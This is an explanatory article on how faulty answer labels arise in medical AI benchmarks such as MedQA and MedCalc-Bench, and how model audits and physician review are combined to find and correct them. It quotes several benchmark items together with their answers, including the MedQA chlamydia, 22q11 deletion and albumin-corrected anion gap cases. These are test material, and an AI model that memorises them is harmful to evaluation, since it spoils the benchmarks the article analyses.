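# How clinicians and AI models jointly check the answers in medical benchmarks

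## What a medical benchmark label is and how it can be wrong

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with stored answers, which researchers use to measure how well an AI model handles medical tasks. They run the model on every question, compare its answers with the stored ones and report the share that match. Some of the stored answers are wrong, and some questions have no correct answer. There are too few physicians to recheck every question in benchmarks that contain thousands, so benchmark builders have begun to split the work between AI models, which read all the questions and mark the doubtful ones, and physicians, who judge a selected subset.

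A benchmark is made up of items. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and gives a typical item. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun, his urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture is negative. This description is the case. The question asks for the most likely cause, and the options are the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the autoimmune disease lupus. The benchmark file records chlamydia as the right choice. This stored answer is the reference label, and a model that picks any other option gets no point.

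Ground truth is the correct answer. A label is somebody's estimate of it, made on a certain date from certain information, though papers often call the label "ground truth" too. White cells and a negative culture make chlamydia the most likely of the four options, but they do not prove that the man has it. Jin and colleagues also define the task as choosing the "most appropriate" option. Checking a label like this one takes medical judgement rather than a calculation anyone can redo, and physicians' judgements differ.

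### Where labels come from

The best-known benchmarks take their labels from exam questions. For MedQA, Jin and colleagues collected 12,723 English questions from real US exams and mock tests that were free online, and set aside 1,273 of them as the test set. The labels may not come from an exam board. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, traced MedQA items that a model had missed to the study sites Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, where the label is presumably the view of the site's editors. MedMCQA is larger, with about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams of 1991 to 2022 and from mock tests, according to *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026). Its items are harder to trace because, according to Liu and colleagues, there is no single maintained source to compare them with.

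Published case reports give more reliable labels. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on 303 cases from the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In these conferences, a physician reasons through a difficult case, and the journal then prints the diagnosis. That diagnosis is the label, and it is usually based on a tissue sample or another decisive test.

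When a question has no official answer, benchmark builders use panels of physicians. Saab and colleagues also had three physicians judge whether a given condition was present in each of 200 sets of hospital notes, and took the majority view as the label. The label doesn't record whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. Items in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, have no single right answer. Warner and colleagues report that 262 physicians instead wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies.

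Software that extracts labels from patient charts is cheaper than a panel, but it makes odd mistakes. *ClinicalBench* (2026) is a set of questions on hospital records, and one emergency physician reviewed 120 of the questions. The extraction software had treated "history of" a disease as meaning that the disease was over, although a patient with a history of diabetes normally still has it. In the category with this error, 56.7% of the labels were wrong. In the category on changes, every label was wrong because the software had confused drugs ordered during the hospital stay with drugs prescribed at discharge.

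Models now write labels as well. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) had two models write textbooks about an invented organ, the Glianorex, and then 488 English exam questions with answers. Two physicians gave a sample of 100 questions nearly full marks for quality, yet each answered only 27% of them correctly, about what guessing would give. They could tell that the questions looked like exam questions, but they could not check the labels without the textbooks. The original labels in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of clinical score calculations, also depend on values that GPT-4 extracted from patient notes.

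### Five kinds of fault

In the simplest fault, the case and the question are sound but the label is wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), a re-audit of MedCalc-Bench, gives an example in which GPT-4 had apparently entered a patient's haemoglobin as albumin. Haemoglobin is normally about three times as high as albumin in the same units, so the result was physiologically impossible.

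Other labels may have been right originally, but the items have lost the information that supports them. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found a MedQA item about a woman's nails that is missing its photograph, and another that depends on a missing ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. A MedMCQA item on the concentration of the eye drug tropicamide lists four numbers as options without units. These gaps are easy to spot from the wording. Liu and colleagues describe a less obvious gap in an item about a 43-year-old woman with burning behind the breastbone, hand pain in winter and a chronic cough. The original question came with a chest scan that showed scarring of the lungs, but the text never mentions the scan, so a search for phrases such as "is shown" would miss this item.

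The missing piece can also be a single line of text. In one MedQA item, a 3-month-old girl coughs, struggles for breath while feeding and is listless. She has never turned blue. Her pediatrician hears a high-pitched murmur that lasts throughout the heart's contraction and is loudest at the lower left edge of the breastbone. The test-taker must choose which of four things is associated with the most likely cause: a deletion on chromosome 22 (22q11), a deletion on chromosome 7, exposure to lithium in the womb, or alcohol use by the mother.

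A physician can narrow the answer to two options from these details. The murmur and the trouble with feeding suggest a hole between the heart's two lower chambers. Lithium exposure is associated with a different defect, in a valve on the right side of the heart, and the chromosome 7 deletion with a narrowing above the aortic valve. But such holes are more common both in children with the 22q11 deletion and in children whose mothers drank during pregnancy, and nothing in the case distinguishes the two. The study site later added a sentence: "Tetany is noted when taking the blood pressure." Tetany is muscle spasm, here caused by low calcium in the blood, and a tightening blood pressure cuff can trigger it. Children with the 22q11 deletion often have underdeveloped parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium. Alcohol exposure does not explain the spasm, so with the added sentence, the answer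 is the 22q11 deletion. MedQA still has the older wording, without that sentence.

Liu and colleagues class this item as ambiguous, which is also fair, since a missing detail is often why an item has several defensible answers. In another of their examples, a 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease has bacteria in her urine and no complaints, but her daughter reports that she has trouble finding the remote control and her keys. The options are three antibiotics and no treatment. Physicians generally don't treat such bacteria in a patient without symptoms, but new confusion might count as a symptom, and the MedQA wording doesn't make clear whether the forgetfulness is new. The study site's revised version makes clear that it is not.

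The answer options can also make a question ambiguous. An item from CareQA, another exam-style benchmark, describes a diabetic man with a fever and a hot, painful swelling near the anus. It lists surgical drainage and antibiotics as competing answers, but the physician who reviewed it for Warner and colleagues noted that the patient should have both.

A label that was correct when it was written can become wrong when medical guidance changes. Until 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that issues national advice on screening, recommended that women at average risk start routine mammograms at 50. It now recommends starting at 40. If a benchmark includes a 2019 exam question with "50" as its label, a model that gives the current advice is marked wrong.

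The last kind of error is a mismatch between the case and the question. High blood sugar draws water into the bloodstream and dilutes the sodium there, and physicians use a formula to correct the sodium reading for this. The MedCalc-Bench re-audit found an item that called for the correction in a patient whose blood sugar was low. The formula still yields a number, but it has no clinical meaning. The right response is abstention, which means answering that the item cannot be resolved from the information given, but a benchmark that stores a number as the label marks that response wrong.

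Wrong labels seem to be a minority of these faults. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the labels of 612 items from four benchmarks. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the label, then checked every objection. Of the 125 objections that survived, 22 concerned wrong labels, 3 outdated labels, 37 items where another option was equally defensible, and 63 items that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Most of the 612 were items on which models had disagreed or failed, so the figures show the mix of faults but not how common they are in a whole benchmark. They are also a model's verdicts, which clinicians have not yet reviewed. If the mix is anywhere near right, changing the labelled answer would fix only about a fifth of the faulty items. The rest would have to be removed, given a second accepted answer, or have their missing text restored.

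### The 2024 relabelling of MedQA

The best-known figures for how often benchmark labels are wrong come from Saab and colleagues, who had 18 US primary care physicians review all 1,273 items in the MedQA test set. They collected at least three independent ratings for each item.

The physician first saw the case, the question and the four options without the label, and picked one option, several or none. The physician also reported whether the item referred to something absent, such as a figure or a lab result, and whether having it might change the answer. The physician then saw the label and could keep or revise the answer. The team withheld the label until this point so that it would not influence the judgement about missing information. The team counted a label error when the physician's final answer still left out the labelled option, and an ambiguity when the final answer included more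 than one option.

To decide which items were unfit, the team drew a committee of three raters for each item, repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the results. By unanimous vote, 3.8% of the items lacked necessary information, 2.9% had label errors and 0.7% were ambiguous, for a total of 7.4%, or about 94 items. The same physician could fill two seats on a committee, so a unanimous vote did not always mean that three different physicians agreed. With a simple majority, the team discarded up to 20.9% of the items. Removing the items unanimously judged unfit raised the score of the team's own model, Med-Gemini, from 91.1% to 91.8%, and using the majority rule instead raised it to 92.9%.

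The physicians' chosen options overlapped by only about 50% on average before they saw the label and by about 75% afterwards. Some of that rise may be correction, since a generalist can recognise an answer they could not recall, and some may be anchoring, where seeing an answer makes a person more likely to choose it. The study cannot separate the two, because nobody showed the physicians a false label to see whether they would accept it. If anchoring was strong, 2.9% is too low, since physicians who accepted a wrong label would not have reported an error. The figure could also be too high, because the raters were generalists who faced questions from many specialties without instructions to look anything up, and they may have rejected some correct labels.

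The relabelling is more than two years old, but its result matters more now than it did then. In September 2026, the two best models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested each scored 94.7% on the same 1,273 items. Each missed 68 items, fewer than the physicians had found unfit.

### Why neither physicians nor models suffice alone

The physicians in the 2024 study took 255 seconds per item on average. At that pace, rating each item in the MedQA test set three times would take about 270 hours. Rating all of MedMCQA the same way would take about 41,000 hours, or about twenty working years for one person, though its short factual questions would probably go faster. Someone would also have to repeat part of the work whenever guidance changed. Even after three ratings, the correct answer may still be uncertain, because the physicians can disagree and someone then has to decide between their answers,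 a step known as adjudication.

Models are cheap enough to run on every item in a benchmark. Warner and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers against the labels, and found that some of the newer graders had enough knowledge to correct poor labels. They called this both a benefit and an issue. A grader that overrides a label without reporting it may be right, but nobody has checked the correction, and the answer is no longer graded against the published label.

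Models can also all miss an item whose label is correct, so treating their shared failure as proof of a bad label can spoil good items. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiments, all twelve models in the main comparison missed the same 107 items out of 3,076. The audit upheld its objection to the label in 65 of these. The other 42 labels were sound, as far as the auditing model could determine.

A model's approval doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, either. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that answers questions using European heart guidelines and has a model verify each claim. In a blind review, experts found errors in 5 of 100 claims that the verifier had accepted. The sample included extra claims that a second model had disputed, so the estimated error rate for all accepted claims is lower, at 3.2%,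 with a wide margin (0.7% to 6.7%). None of the five claims was made up, but one gave a heart rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another turned a class IIa recommendation into the stronger class I. Errors this small are enough to make a label wrong when it is a single number or a choice between two similar treatments.

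## One audit from start to finish: MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's record and work out a clinical score from it. Each label is the result of a calculation, so a reader can often see which step went wrong. Ye and colleagues re-audited the benchmark between July and October 2025 and released their paper, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, that December, revising it in 2026. They had a model examine all 1,047 test items twice, first with the reference label in view and then without it. Three physicians then recomputed 50 of the items on which the old and new labels conflicted.

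### How GPT-4 and 55 scripts made the original labels

A clinical score condenses several facts about a patient into one number that helps a physician judge a risk or choose a treatment. Physicians usually get it from an online calculator, and many use the website MDCalc. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is built on 55 calculators that MDCalc lists as popular. Of these, 19 add up points according to rules and 36 put measurements into an equation.

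Ye and colleagues describe such a calculation as two steps. A person or model first reads the inputs from the case, and a fixed rule then combines them into a score. For a case C and questions q₁ to qₘ, one for each input, the reading step f gives the inputs xᵢ = f(C, qᵢ), and the rule g gives the score y = g(x₁, …, xₘ).

Their example is the LACE score, which estimates the risk that a patient will soon be back in hospital. A 72-year-old man came in through the emergency department with worsening heart failure and stayed four days. He scored 2 on an index of chronic illness and had visited the emergency department twice in the previous five months. He gets 4 points for the length of stay, 3 for the emergency admission, 2 for chronic illness and 2 for the visits, for a total of 11. If the record lacked one of these inputs, the score could not be computed, and the right answer would be to abstain.

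Khandekar and colleagues automated both steps. They started from a pool of more than 180,000 public patient notes, most of them from published case reports. GPT-3.5 searched each note for 32 common inputs, such as weight and heart rate, and judged whether a given calculator was meant for that kind of patient. GPT-4 then extracted the inputs that the calculator needed. The team kept up to 20 notes per calculator, each containing all the required numbers and at least half of all the inputs. Medical professionals checked and corrected the extracted values. A script written for each calculator then computed the label and printed the working.

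This procedure found usable notes for 34 of the 55 calculators. For some of the other 21, a script filled a template with random but plausible values, producing notes such as a list of three opioid drugs with their daily doses. For the rest, including the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is, clinicians wrote notes around values chosen in advance. Nobody has to extract values that were set before the note was written, so a wrong label is more likely to come from the script.

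The extraction step was error-prone, as a sample of model output in the benchmark's supplement shows. The note describes a 23-year-old man with a pulse of 110 and gives no blood pressure, but the output lists a systolic blood pressure of 110. It also gives his bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood in liver disease, as "0.34 centimeters", which is the thickness of his gallbladder wall on ultrasound. His bilirubin was 7.93 mg/dL. This output came from the early search for suitable notes, so the two mistakes may not have reached any label. The human reviewers had to catch the same kind of mistake in GPT-4's output too.

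Ye and colleagues had doubts about how many errors the reviewers caught. Khandekar and colleagues had told GPT-4 to list the values without reasoning first, and they did not report how often the reviewers disagreed with it. It was also unclear whether physicians had checked the 55 scripts against the formulas on MDCalc.

### Phase 1: checking the label with the label in view

The first phase was a label-visible audit, in which a model sees the reference label and checks whether it is right. Ye and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest reasoning models, and let it search Google. They gave it the case, the question, the label, the values that GPT-4 had extracted and a description of the formula, so it could check each step as well as the final number. They told it to flag a label only if the error was clinically significant.

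Ye and colleagues ran the model five times on each item and flagged the item if at least four runs marked it as faulty. If the runs are independent and each marks the item as faulty with probability p, the chance of a flag is 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. This chance is only 0.7% for a sound item with p = 0.2, and 74% for a faulty item with p = 0.8. The rule therefore removes nearly all the chance objections but also misses some real errors, so they expected their count to be too low.

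The rule does not protect against a mistake the model makes every time. If Gemini misapplies a scoring rule the same way in all five runs, p is close to 1 and a sound item will almost certainly be flagged.

The audit flagged 279 of the 1,047 items (26.6%). These items came from 40 of the 55 calculators, so the problems were not limited to a few bad scripts.

As a first test of these flags, a licensed physician reviewed seven of them and agreed with the model each time. This is weak support because he chose the seven himself from his own specialty and read the model's critique along with each item, which could have anchored his judgment. Even if the seven had been drawn at random, agreement on all of them would be compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 59%. He also reviewed none of the 768 items that had passed, so his check could not find errors that the model missed.

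### Three ways a label went wrong

Ye and colleagues read through the flagged items and found errors in the reading step, errors in the rule, and questions that could not be answered from the case. The mix-up of haemoglobin and albumin is an error in the reading step, and its numbers are simple enough to follow through the whole calculation.

The patient is a 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes who started taking the diabetes drug dapagliflozin 20 days earlier. He arrives drowsy and increasingly short of breath, with stomach pain. His blood is dangerously acidic, with a pH of 6.95, and his urine is full of ketones, acids the body makes when it burns fat instead of sugar. The task is to calculate his "albumin corrected anion gap".

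The anion gap is a test for acids that the laboratory does not measure directly. It equals sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, which for this man is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30 mEq/L. A normal gap is about 12 at most, so 30 fits a patient with ketones building up in his blood. Albumin, a protein in the blood, normally accounts for part of the gap, so the corrected version adds 2.5 for every g/dL that albumin is below 4 and subtracts 2.5 for every g/dL that it is above 4.

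The note doesn't give an albumin level, but GPT-4 entered the haemoglobin level, 17.1 g/dL, as the albumin. The script then computed 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = 30 − 32.75 = −2.75, and this became the reference label. The arithmetic is correct, but the result would suggest that a man in severe acidosis has no excess acid.

Gemini identified the swap in phase 1 and concluded that nobody can compute the score from this note. The right label is therefore an abstention. Khandekar and colleagues accept answers to equation items within 5% of the label, so a model gets the point here only for an answer between about −2.89 and −2.61, which in practice requires making the same mistake as GPT-4.

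An error in the rule can make a label wrong even when every input is right. The Glasgow Coma Scale adds a score for eye opening (1 to 4), one for speech (1 to 5) and one for movement (1 to 6), so a fully alert patient has 15 points. Ye and colleagues found a label for which the code had added one of these scores twice. If that were the eye score, a fully alert patient would get 19 points instead of 15.

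In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) independently compared all 55 scripts with the published formulas and reported more than 20 mistakes. In the script for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds points for chronic illnesses, "liver disease" was misspelt in a variable name, so no patient received points for it. In the script for a cirrhosis score, two digits were swapped in the number that converts bilirubin between units. The script for APACHE II, a score for patients in intensive care, left out the points for chronic ill health because two names didn't match. Mistakes like these can affect every item that uses the calculator, whereas a misread value affects only one.

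Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone and relied heavily on language models. Some of the changes replace a published version of a score with a newer one, although the old version was not strictly a mistake. The paper's model tests also used a later release of the benchmark, so the list may not exactly match the labels that Ye and colleagues audited. But anyone can check a line of code against the formula it is supposed to implement, so this part of the argument does not depend on Gemini's judgement.

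In the remaining kind of error, the calculator does not suit the patient or the note lacks information the calculator needs. The sodium item from the previous section is an example. The correction adds 0.024 to the sodium reading for each mg/dL of blood sugar above 100. This patient's blood sugar was 33, so the script subtracted about 1.6 from a sodium of 141 and stored 139.392 as the label.

The albumin item has this fault too. GPT-4 produced the number by misreading the note, but the note gives no albumin value, so even a perfect reading would not have produced an answer. Knowing how a label went wrong does not settle what should replace it. Ye and colleagues propose keeping unanswerable items in the benchmark, labeling them as abstentions, and telling the tested models that they may abstain. Other researchers have begun to act on the audits. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable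 Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) cites them as a reason to test on a corrected release.

### Phase 2: computing the answer afresh

A label-visible audit can reject a label without supplying a better one, and the model sees the old answer throughout. For the second phase, Ye and colleagues therefore used blind recomputation, in which a model answers the item without seeing the reference label or anyone else's answer. They again used Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it only the case and the question. It could search Google and run Python code, and it could abstain.

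Five copies of the model worked on each item separately. If at least four of them agreed, their answer became the new label. Numbers had to match to two decimal places, and dates had to match exactly. Four abstentions also counted as agreement. If fewer than four agreed, the team deferred the item without giving it a new label.

This gave confident labels for 887 items and left 160 without one. Ye and colleagues think the deferred items are probably the hardest. But some may have been deferred because the voting rule compares answers to two decimal places, a far stricter standard than the benchmark's own. If the label for a patient's kidney function is 60, the benchmark accepts anything from 57 to 63, but two runs that give 60.21 and 60.24 disagree under the voting rule. Runs that round an intermediate result differently could therefore fail to reach a majority, even when the difference between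 their answers wouldn't matter to a physician.

The team then compared each new label with the original. For numbers, they used this measure:

relative error = |original − new| / max(|original|, |new|)

They flagged an item if the difference between the two labels, divided by the larger one, was above 0.05, in line with the benchmark's 5% tolerance. Suppose the original label is 10 and the new one is 8. The relative error is 2/10, or 20%. If 8 is correct, the original is actually off by 2/8, or 25%. Dividing by the larger number therefore never overstates the error of one label when the other is right. Dates conflicted if they were more than a day apart, and a new label of abstention always conflicted with a number.

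| Result of the blind recomputation | Items | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| New label within the tolerance | 601 | 57.4% |
| New label outside the tolerance | 220 | 21.0% |
| New label is an abstention | 66 | 6.3% |
| No confident new label | 160 | 15.3% |

The second and third rows add up to the 286 flagged items. In the first version of the paper, Ye and colleagues divided 286 by the 887 items with confident labels and reported that 32.2% of the labels were probably wrong. Their revised abstract says that at least 27% of the test labels are "likely erroneous or incomputable". That matches 286 divided by all 1,047 items, which counts the 160 deferred items as if they had passed. This figure is more cautious, but "at least" is still too strong if some of the flags are mistaken, and phase 3 suggests that some are.

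The threshold is also stricter for some kinds of score than for others. On a whole-point scale, a one-point difference exceeds 5% whenever the higher label is below 20. An original label of 0 and a new label of 1 have a relative error of 100%, although a physician might consider the two nearly the same. When an equation yields values in the hundreds, the two labels can differ by several units without being flagged.

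The two phases produced almost the same number of flags, 279 and 286, but this doesn't confirm that the flags were correct, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did the work both times. If it misapplies a formula or habitually misreads a certain kind of note, it can flag a correct label in phase 1 and then compute the same wrong replacement in phase 2. The criteria also differed, with phase 1 based on clinical significance and phase 2 on a numerical cut-off. The two phases could also have flagged different items despite the similar totals.

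Both phases can miss an error if Gemini makes the same mistake as GPT-4, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some faulty labels may never be found as a result. In phase 2, the new label would match the old one and the item would pass. The researchers later made a rough estimate of the error across the whole test set, but it depends on assumptions about items that no physician had recomputed.

They applied the same blind procedure to 5,183 items from the benchmark's training set and obtained confident labels for 4,593. They then used those labels to test how corrected labels affect training.

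### Phase 3: three physicians and 50 contested items

For the final phase, Ye and colleagues brought in a pediatrician, an anesthesiologist and an oncologist, all from one healthcare system. The team sorted the flagged items by relative error, with the abstentions at the top. The physicians then marked the calculators within their specialties. The team chose 50 items from the sorted list and gave each to one physician with the right background.

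The physicians saw the case and the question but neither of the two labels, so they could not just pick one. They worked out the score by hand or declared the item unanswerable. Ye and colleagues treated each physician's answer as the ground truth and counted how often the labels agreed with it. A label agreed if it was within 5% of the physician's answer for a measurement, or within one point for a whole-number score below 20. If the physician had abstained, the label had to be an abstention too.

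The new labels agreed with the physicians on 37 of the 50 items (74%; 95% confidence interval, 60% to 84%), and the original labels on 10 (20%; 11% to 33%). Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap this wide, even with so few items.

The team picked these 50 items because the two labels conflicted, and preferred those with the largest conflicts. None of the 601 items on which the labels agreed could enter the sample, so the 20% is not the accuracy of the original benchmark. The comparison shows which label is more likely to be right when the two are far apart, and the result clearly favours the new labels.

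It also means a flag doesn't prove an error. The original label matched the physician's answer on ten of the items that phase 2 had marked as probably wrong, and these ten came from the part of the list where the conflict was greatest. On at least three items, neither label matched the physician's answer.

A good share of the improvement came from allowing the answer that no score can be computed. The physicians gave a number for 34 of the 50 items, so they seem to have abstained on the other 16. The original labels include no abstentions, so they could not match the physicians' answers on any of those 16. On the 34 items with a numerical answer, the original labels were right 10 times (29%), which is still poor.

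Ye and colleagues also measured how far the labels were from the physicians' numbers, using the symmetric mean absolute percentage error. For each item, this takes the difference between the two numbers and divides it by their average size, and it then averages the results over all the items:

sMAPE = (100% / N) × Σ 2|physician − label| / (|physician| + |label|)

If the physician's answer is 10 and the label is 5, the error is 67%. The maximum is 200%. The average error was 72.7% for the original labels (interval 47.9% to 99.1%) and 20.1% for the new ones (8.0% to 35.9%). If every item had the same error, 72.7% would mean that each label was about twice or half the physician's number, and 20.1% would mean that the two differed by roughly a fifth. The averages include only items where both answers were numbers, which was 34 items for the original labels and 33 for the new ones.

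The one-point allowance makes both sets of labels look somewhat better than they would under the benchmark's own rules. Khandekar and colleagues require an exact match on scores that add up points. If the physician's answer is 4 and the new label is 5, the label counts as agreeing in phase 3, but a tested model that correctly answers 4 would be marked wrong. Some of the 37 labels counted as successes may therefore still need correcting before anyone uses them for grading.

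The reliability of the 74% depends on the physicians' answers, which have weaknesses. The three physicians also co-wrote the paper. They could not see the labels, which removes the most direct way of favouring the new ones. But if they knew that the team had chosen the items for their conflicts, they may have been quicker to look for a defect and abstain. Ye and colleagues also write that the physicians recomputed "most" of the items from first principles, but it is unclear how they answered the rest.

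A more serious problem is that only one physician answered each item. In the MedQA relabelling, physicians often chose different options for the same item. Clinical scores leave less room for opinion than exam questions about diagnosis, but physicians can still interpret a long note differently or make arithmetic mistakes. With a single answer per item, nobody can tell whether the 13 disagreements with the new labels are Gemini's mistakes, the physicians' mistakes or two reasonable readings of the same case. Ye and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for a larger panel with several independent answers to each item.

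The physicians' comments suggest that differing readings were common. One frequent difficulty was deciding which date to use. Many notes follow a patient over weeks or months, and the questions rarely specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point of the illness or at discharge. For the labels, Khandekar and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to take the values from the first day of admission, though they conceded that it was sometimes hard to tell which values those were. They did not include this instruction in the questions, so a physician or model that picks another date can calculate the score correctly for that date and still give an answer that differs from the label.

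Changing guidelines caused a similar problem. One calculator converts a patient's opioid doses into the equivalent amount of morphine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to advise multiplying methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12. It now advises multiplying by 4.7 and warns that the conversion becomes unreliable at high doses. A patient on 80 mg a day takes the equivalent of 960 mg of morphine under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one. Some US states still publish guidance based on the older figures, so both answers have official backing.

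Other items had no sensible answer on any date or under any guideline. One asked for the maintenance fluids of a 1.1 kg cat, although the formula comes from human medicine. For such items, Ye and colleagues recommend using abstention as the label or excluding them from the accuracy score. For items whose answer depends on the date or guideline, they recommend adding the time point and the guideline version, so that the physician's answer, the model's answer and the label all refer to the same question.

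## How models look for faulty labels

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, one model searched MedCalc-Bench for faults by first judging each label and then recomputing the answer without using the label. Researchers also pool the answers of different models, look for suspicious patterns in models' probabilities or scores, and compare labels with source documents. These methods differ mainly in what the checker sees.

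| Method | What the checker receives | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Label-visible audit | The case, the question and the label | A verdict on the label, usually with a reason |
| Blind recomputation | The case and the question | A new answer to compare with the label |
| Voting across models | Several models' answers or verdicts | A flag and the size of the majority behind it |
| Statistical detection | A model's probabilities, or many models' right and wrong answers | A list of items in order of suspicion |
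| Checking against sources | The label and passages from a paper, guideline or report | A verdict on whether the passages support the label |

### Precision and recall

A checker can miss a faulty item or flag a sound one. Recall is the share of faulty items it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty. A checker flags 40 of the faulty items (80%) and 95 of the 950 sound ones (10%). Its recall is 80%, but only 40 of its 135 flags are correct, so its precision is about 30%. A physician who reviews every flag will see more than two sound items for each faulty one, and 10 faulty items will remain among the 865 that passed.

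The precision is low because sound items outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. If 300 of the 1,000 items were faulty, the same checker would flag 240 of them and 70 sound ones, for a precision of 77%. A checker's precision on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its precision on another with a different error rate.

A model can also get high recall by flagging nearly everything. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested open models on clinical notes, about half of which contained an error. On one test set, the small model Gemma 3 4B caught 99.7% of the faulty notes because it flagged 98.7% of all notes. Its precision was 53%, about what random flagging would give. The best-balanced model caught 64% of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 36% of the sound ones, for a precision of 66%. At the same rates, its precision would be about 9% on a benchmark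 where 5% of the items are faulty.

Experts can measure precision by reviewing only the items a model flagged. Measuring recall takes more work because they must also find the faulty items the model missed, and most studies skip this step.

### Label-visible audits

A label-visible audit is the simplest method to run. The model is given the question with its label and checks whether the label is right. This can reveal a missing image or a second defensible option, which the model's answer alone would not. However, seeing a plausible label may bias the model toward justifying it (anchoring).

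*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known early test on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark with 57 subjects, some of them medical. The team first had 14 human experts check 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions were faulty. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, including one about the best way to prevent Ebola outbreaks, where the labelled answer was to send EU and US army teams to West Africa. The checked set, MMLU-Redux, includes both sound and faulty questions, so the team could use it to measure recall.

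They then asked four models of the time to mark each question as "ok" or "not ok". With a bare instruction, Claude 3 Opus caught 27% of the faulty questions. With a few examples and an instruction to reason step by step, it caught 49%. With the bare instruction and five paragraphs from Wikipedia, it caught 83%.

The last result looks like a large improvement, but most of it came from flagging more questions. Gema and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

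F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With the Wikipedia paragraphs, F1 rose only from 27.0% to 28.7%. The published scores imply that precision fell from about 27% to about 17%, but these estimates are rough because the scores don't fit together exactly and are probably averages over the subjects. The best F2 score, which gives recall more weight than F1 does, was 41.9%. If 9% of the questions are faulty, as in the team's sample, a checker that flags every question gets an F2 of about 33%. The team concluded that the models were not good enough to produce a clean dataset.

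Those models are more than two years old. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a much stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, and had it choose its own answer before rating the label. This should weaken the anchoring, although the model could see the label from the start. They mixed in 60 control questions that all twelve models they tested had answered correctly, without telling Claude which they were. Claude flagged none of the controls and 136 of the other 552 questions, and the second reviewer overturned 11 of these flags.

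The auditor flagged none of the 60 controls, which suggests that it doesn't object at random. But its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, and the controls were questions where a dozen models had already agreed with the label. False alarms are more likely on hard questions, where the auditor itself may be wrong. Without a clinician's verdict on the flags, the experiment can't measure precision or recall.

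### Blind recomputation

In blind recomputation, the model answers the question without seeing the existing label, so the label can't anchor it, and its answer is a candidate for the new label. But every mistake by the model looks like a fault in the benchmark. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the label is wrong or the question has two good answers. A model that can't abstain will answer even when the case lacks the necessary information.

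Having models answer the same question repeatedly helps with careless mistakes. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-level exam Humanity's Last Exam, had several models attempt each question eight times. Reviewers weighed these attempts as evidence alongside the opinions of outside experts, and kept 668 items unchanged.

The largest recent medical application concerns CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans with radiology reports. Each report has 18 labels, each recording whether a particular abnormality, such as a hiatal hernia, is present. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assign all 18 labels again from the text of 24,434 reports, without showing it the old labels. Its instructions were to count a suspected abnormality as present and an unmentioned one as absent, and not to guess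 from general medical knowledge.

The new labels matched the old ones in 96.4% of 439,812 comparisons, leaving about 15,800 conflicts. Roughly a third of these concerned lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes, where agreement was only 79.4%. Some old labels counted a patient as having lymphadenopathy when the report mentioned only small nodes. Others depended on an abbreviation or a negated phrase.

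A radiology fellow then reviewed samples of the conflicts, and a board-certified radiologist made the final decisions. They judged whether the old label, the new one, both or neither fitted the report. Outside lymphadenopathy, they supported GPT-5.4 in 72 of the 97 conflicts where only one label fitted (74%; 95% confidence interval, 65% to 82%). For lymphadenopathy, they supported it in 91 of 99 (92%). These percentages are the precision of the flags. The samples contained equal numbers of conflicts in each direction, regardless of how common each direction was, so the precision across all conflicts could differ somewhat.

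The radiologists also labelled 100 randomly chosen reports from scratch, producing 1,800 labels. Measured against these, the old CT-RATE labels identified abnormalities with an average F1 of 93.8%, and the GPT-5.4 labels with 95.1%. Yamagishi and colleagues don't report the recall, which is the share of the old errors that GPT-5.4 found.

The flags also have a narrower meaning here than in an exam benchmark, because the model and the radiologists worked only from the reports, not the scans. If the original radiologist overlooked a nodule, the new label omits it too.

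### Voting across different models

Running one model several times and combining its answers removes some of its random errors but not its systematic ones. Different models make partly different systematic errors, so combining their answers can be more accurate than relying on any one model. Flagging a label when a single model disagrees with it gives higher recall but lower precision than flagging it only when nearly all the models disagree.

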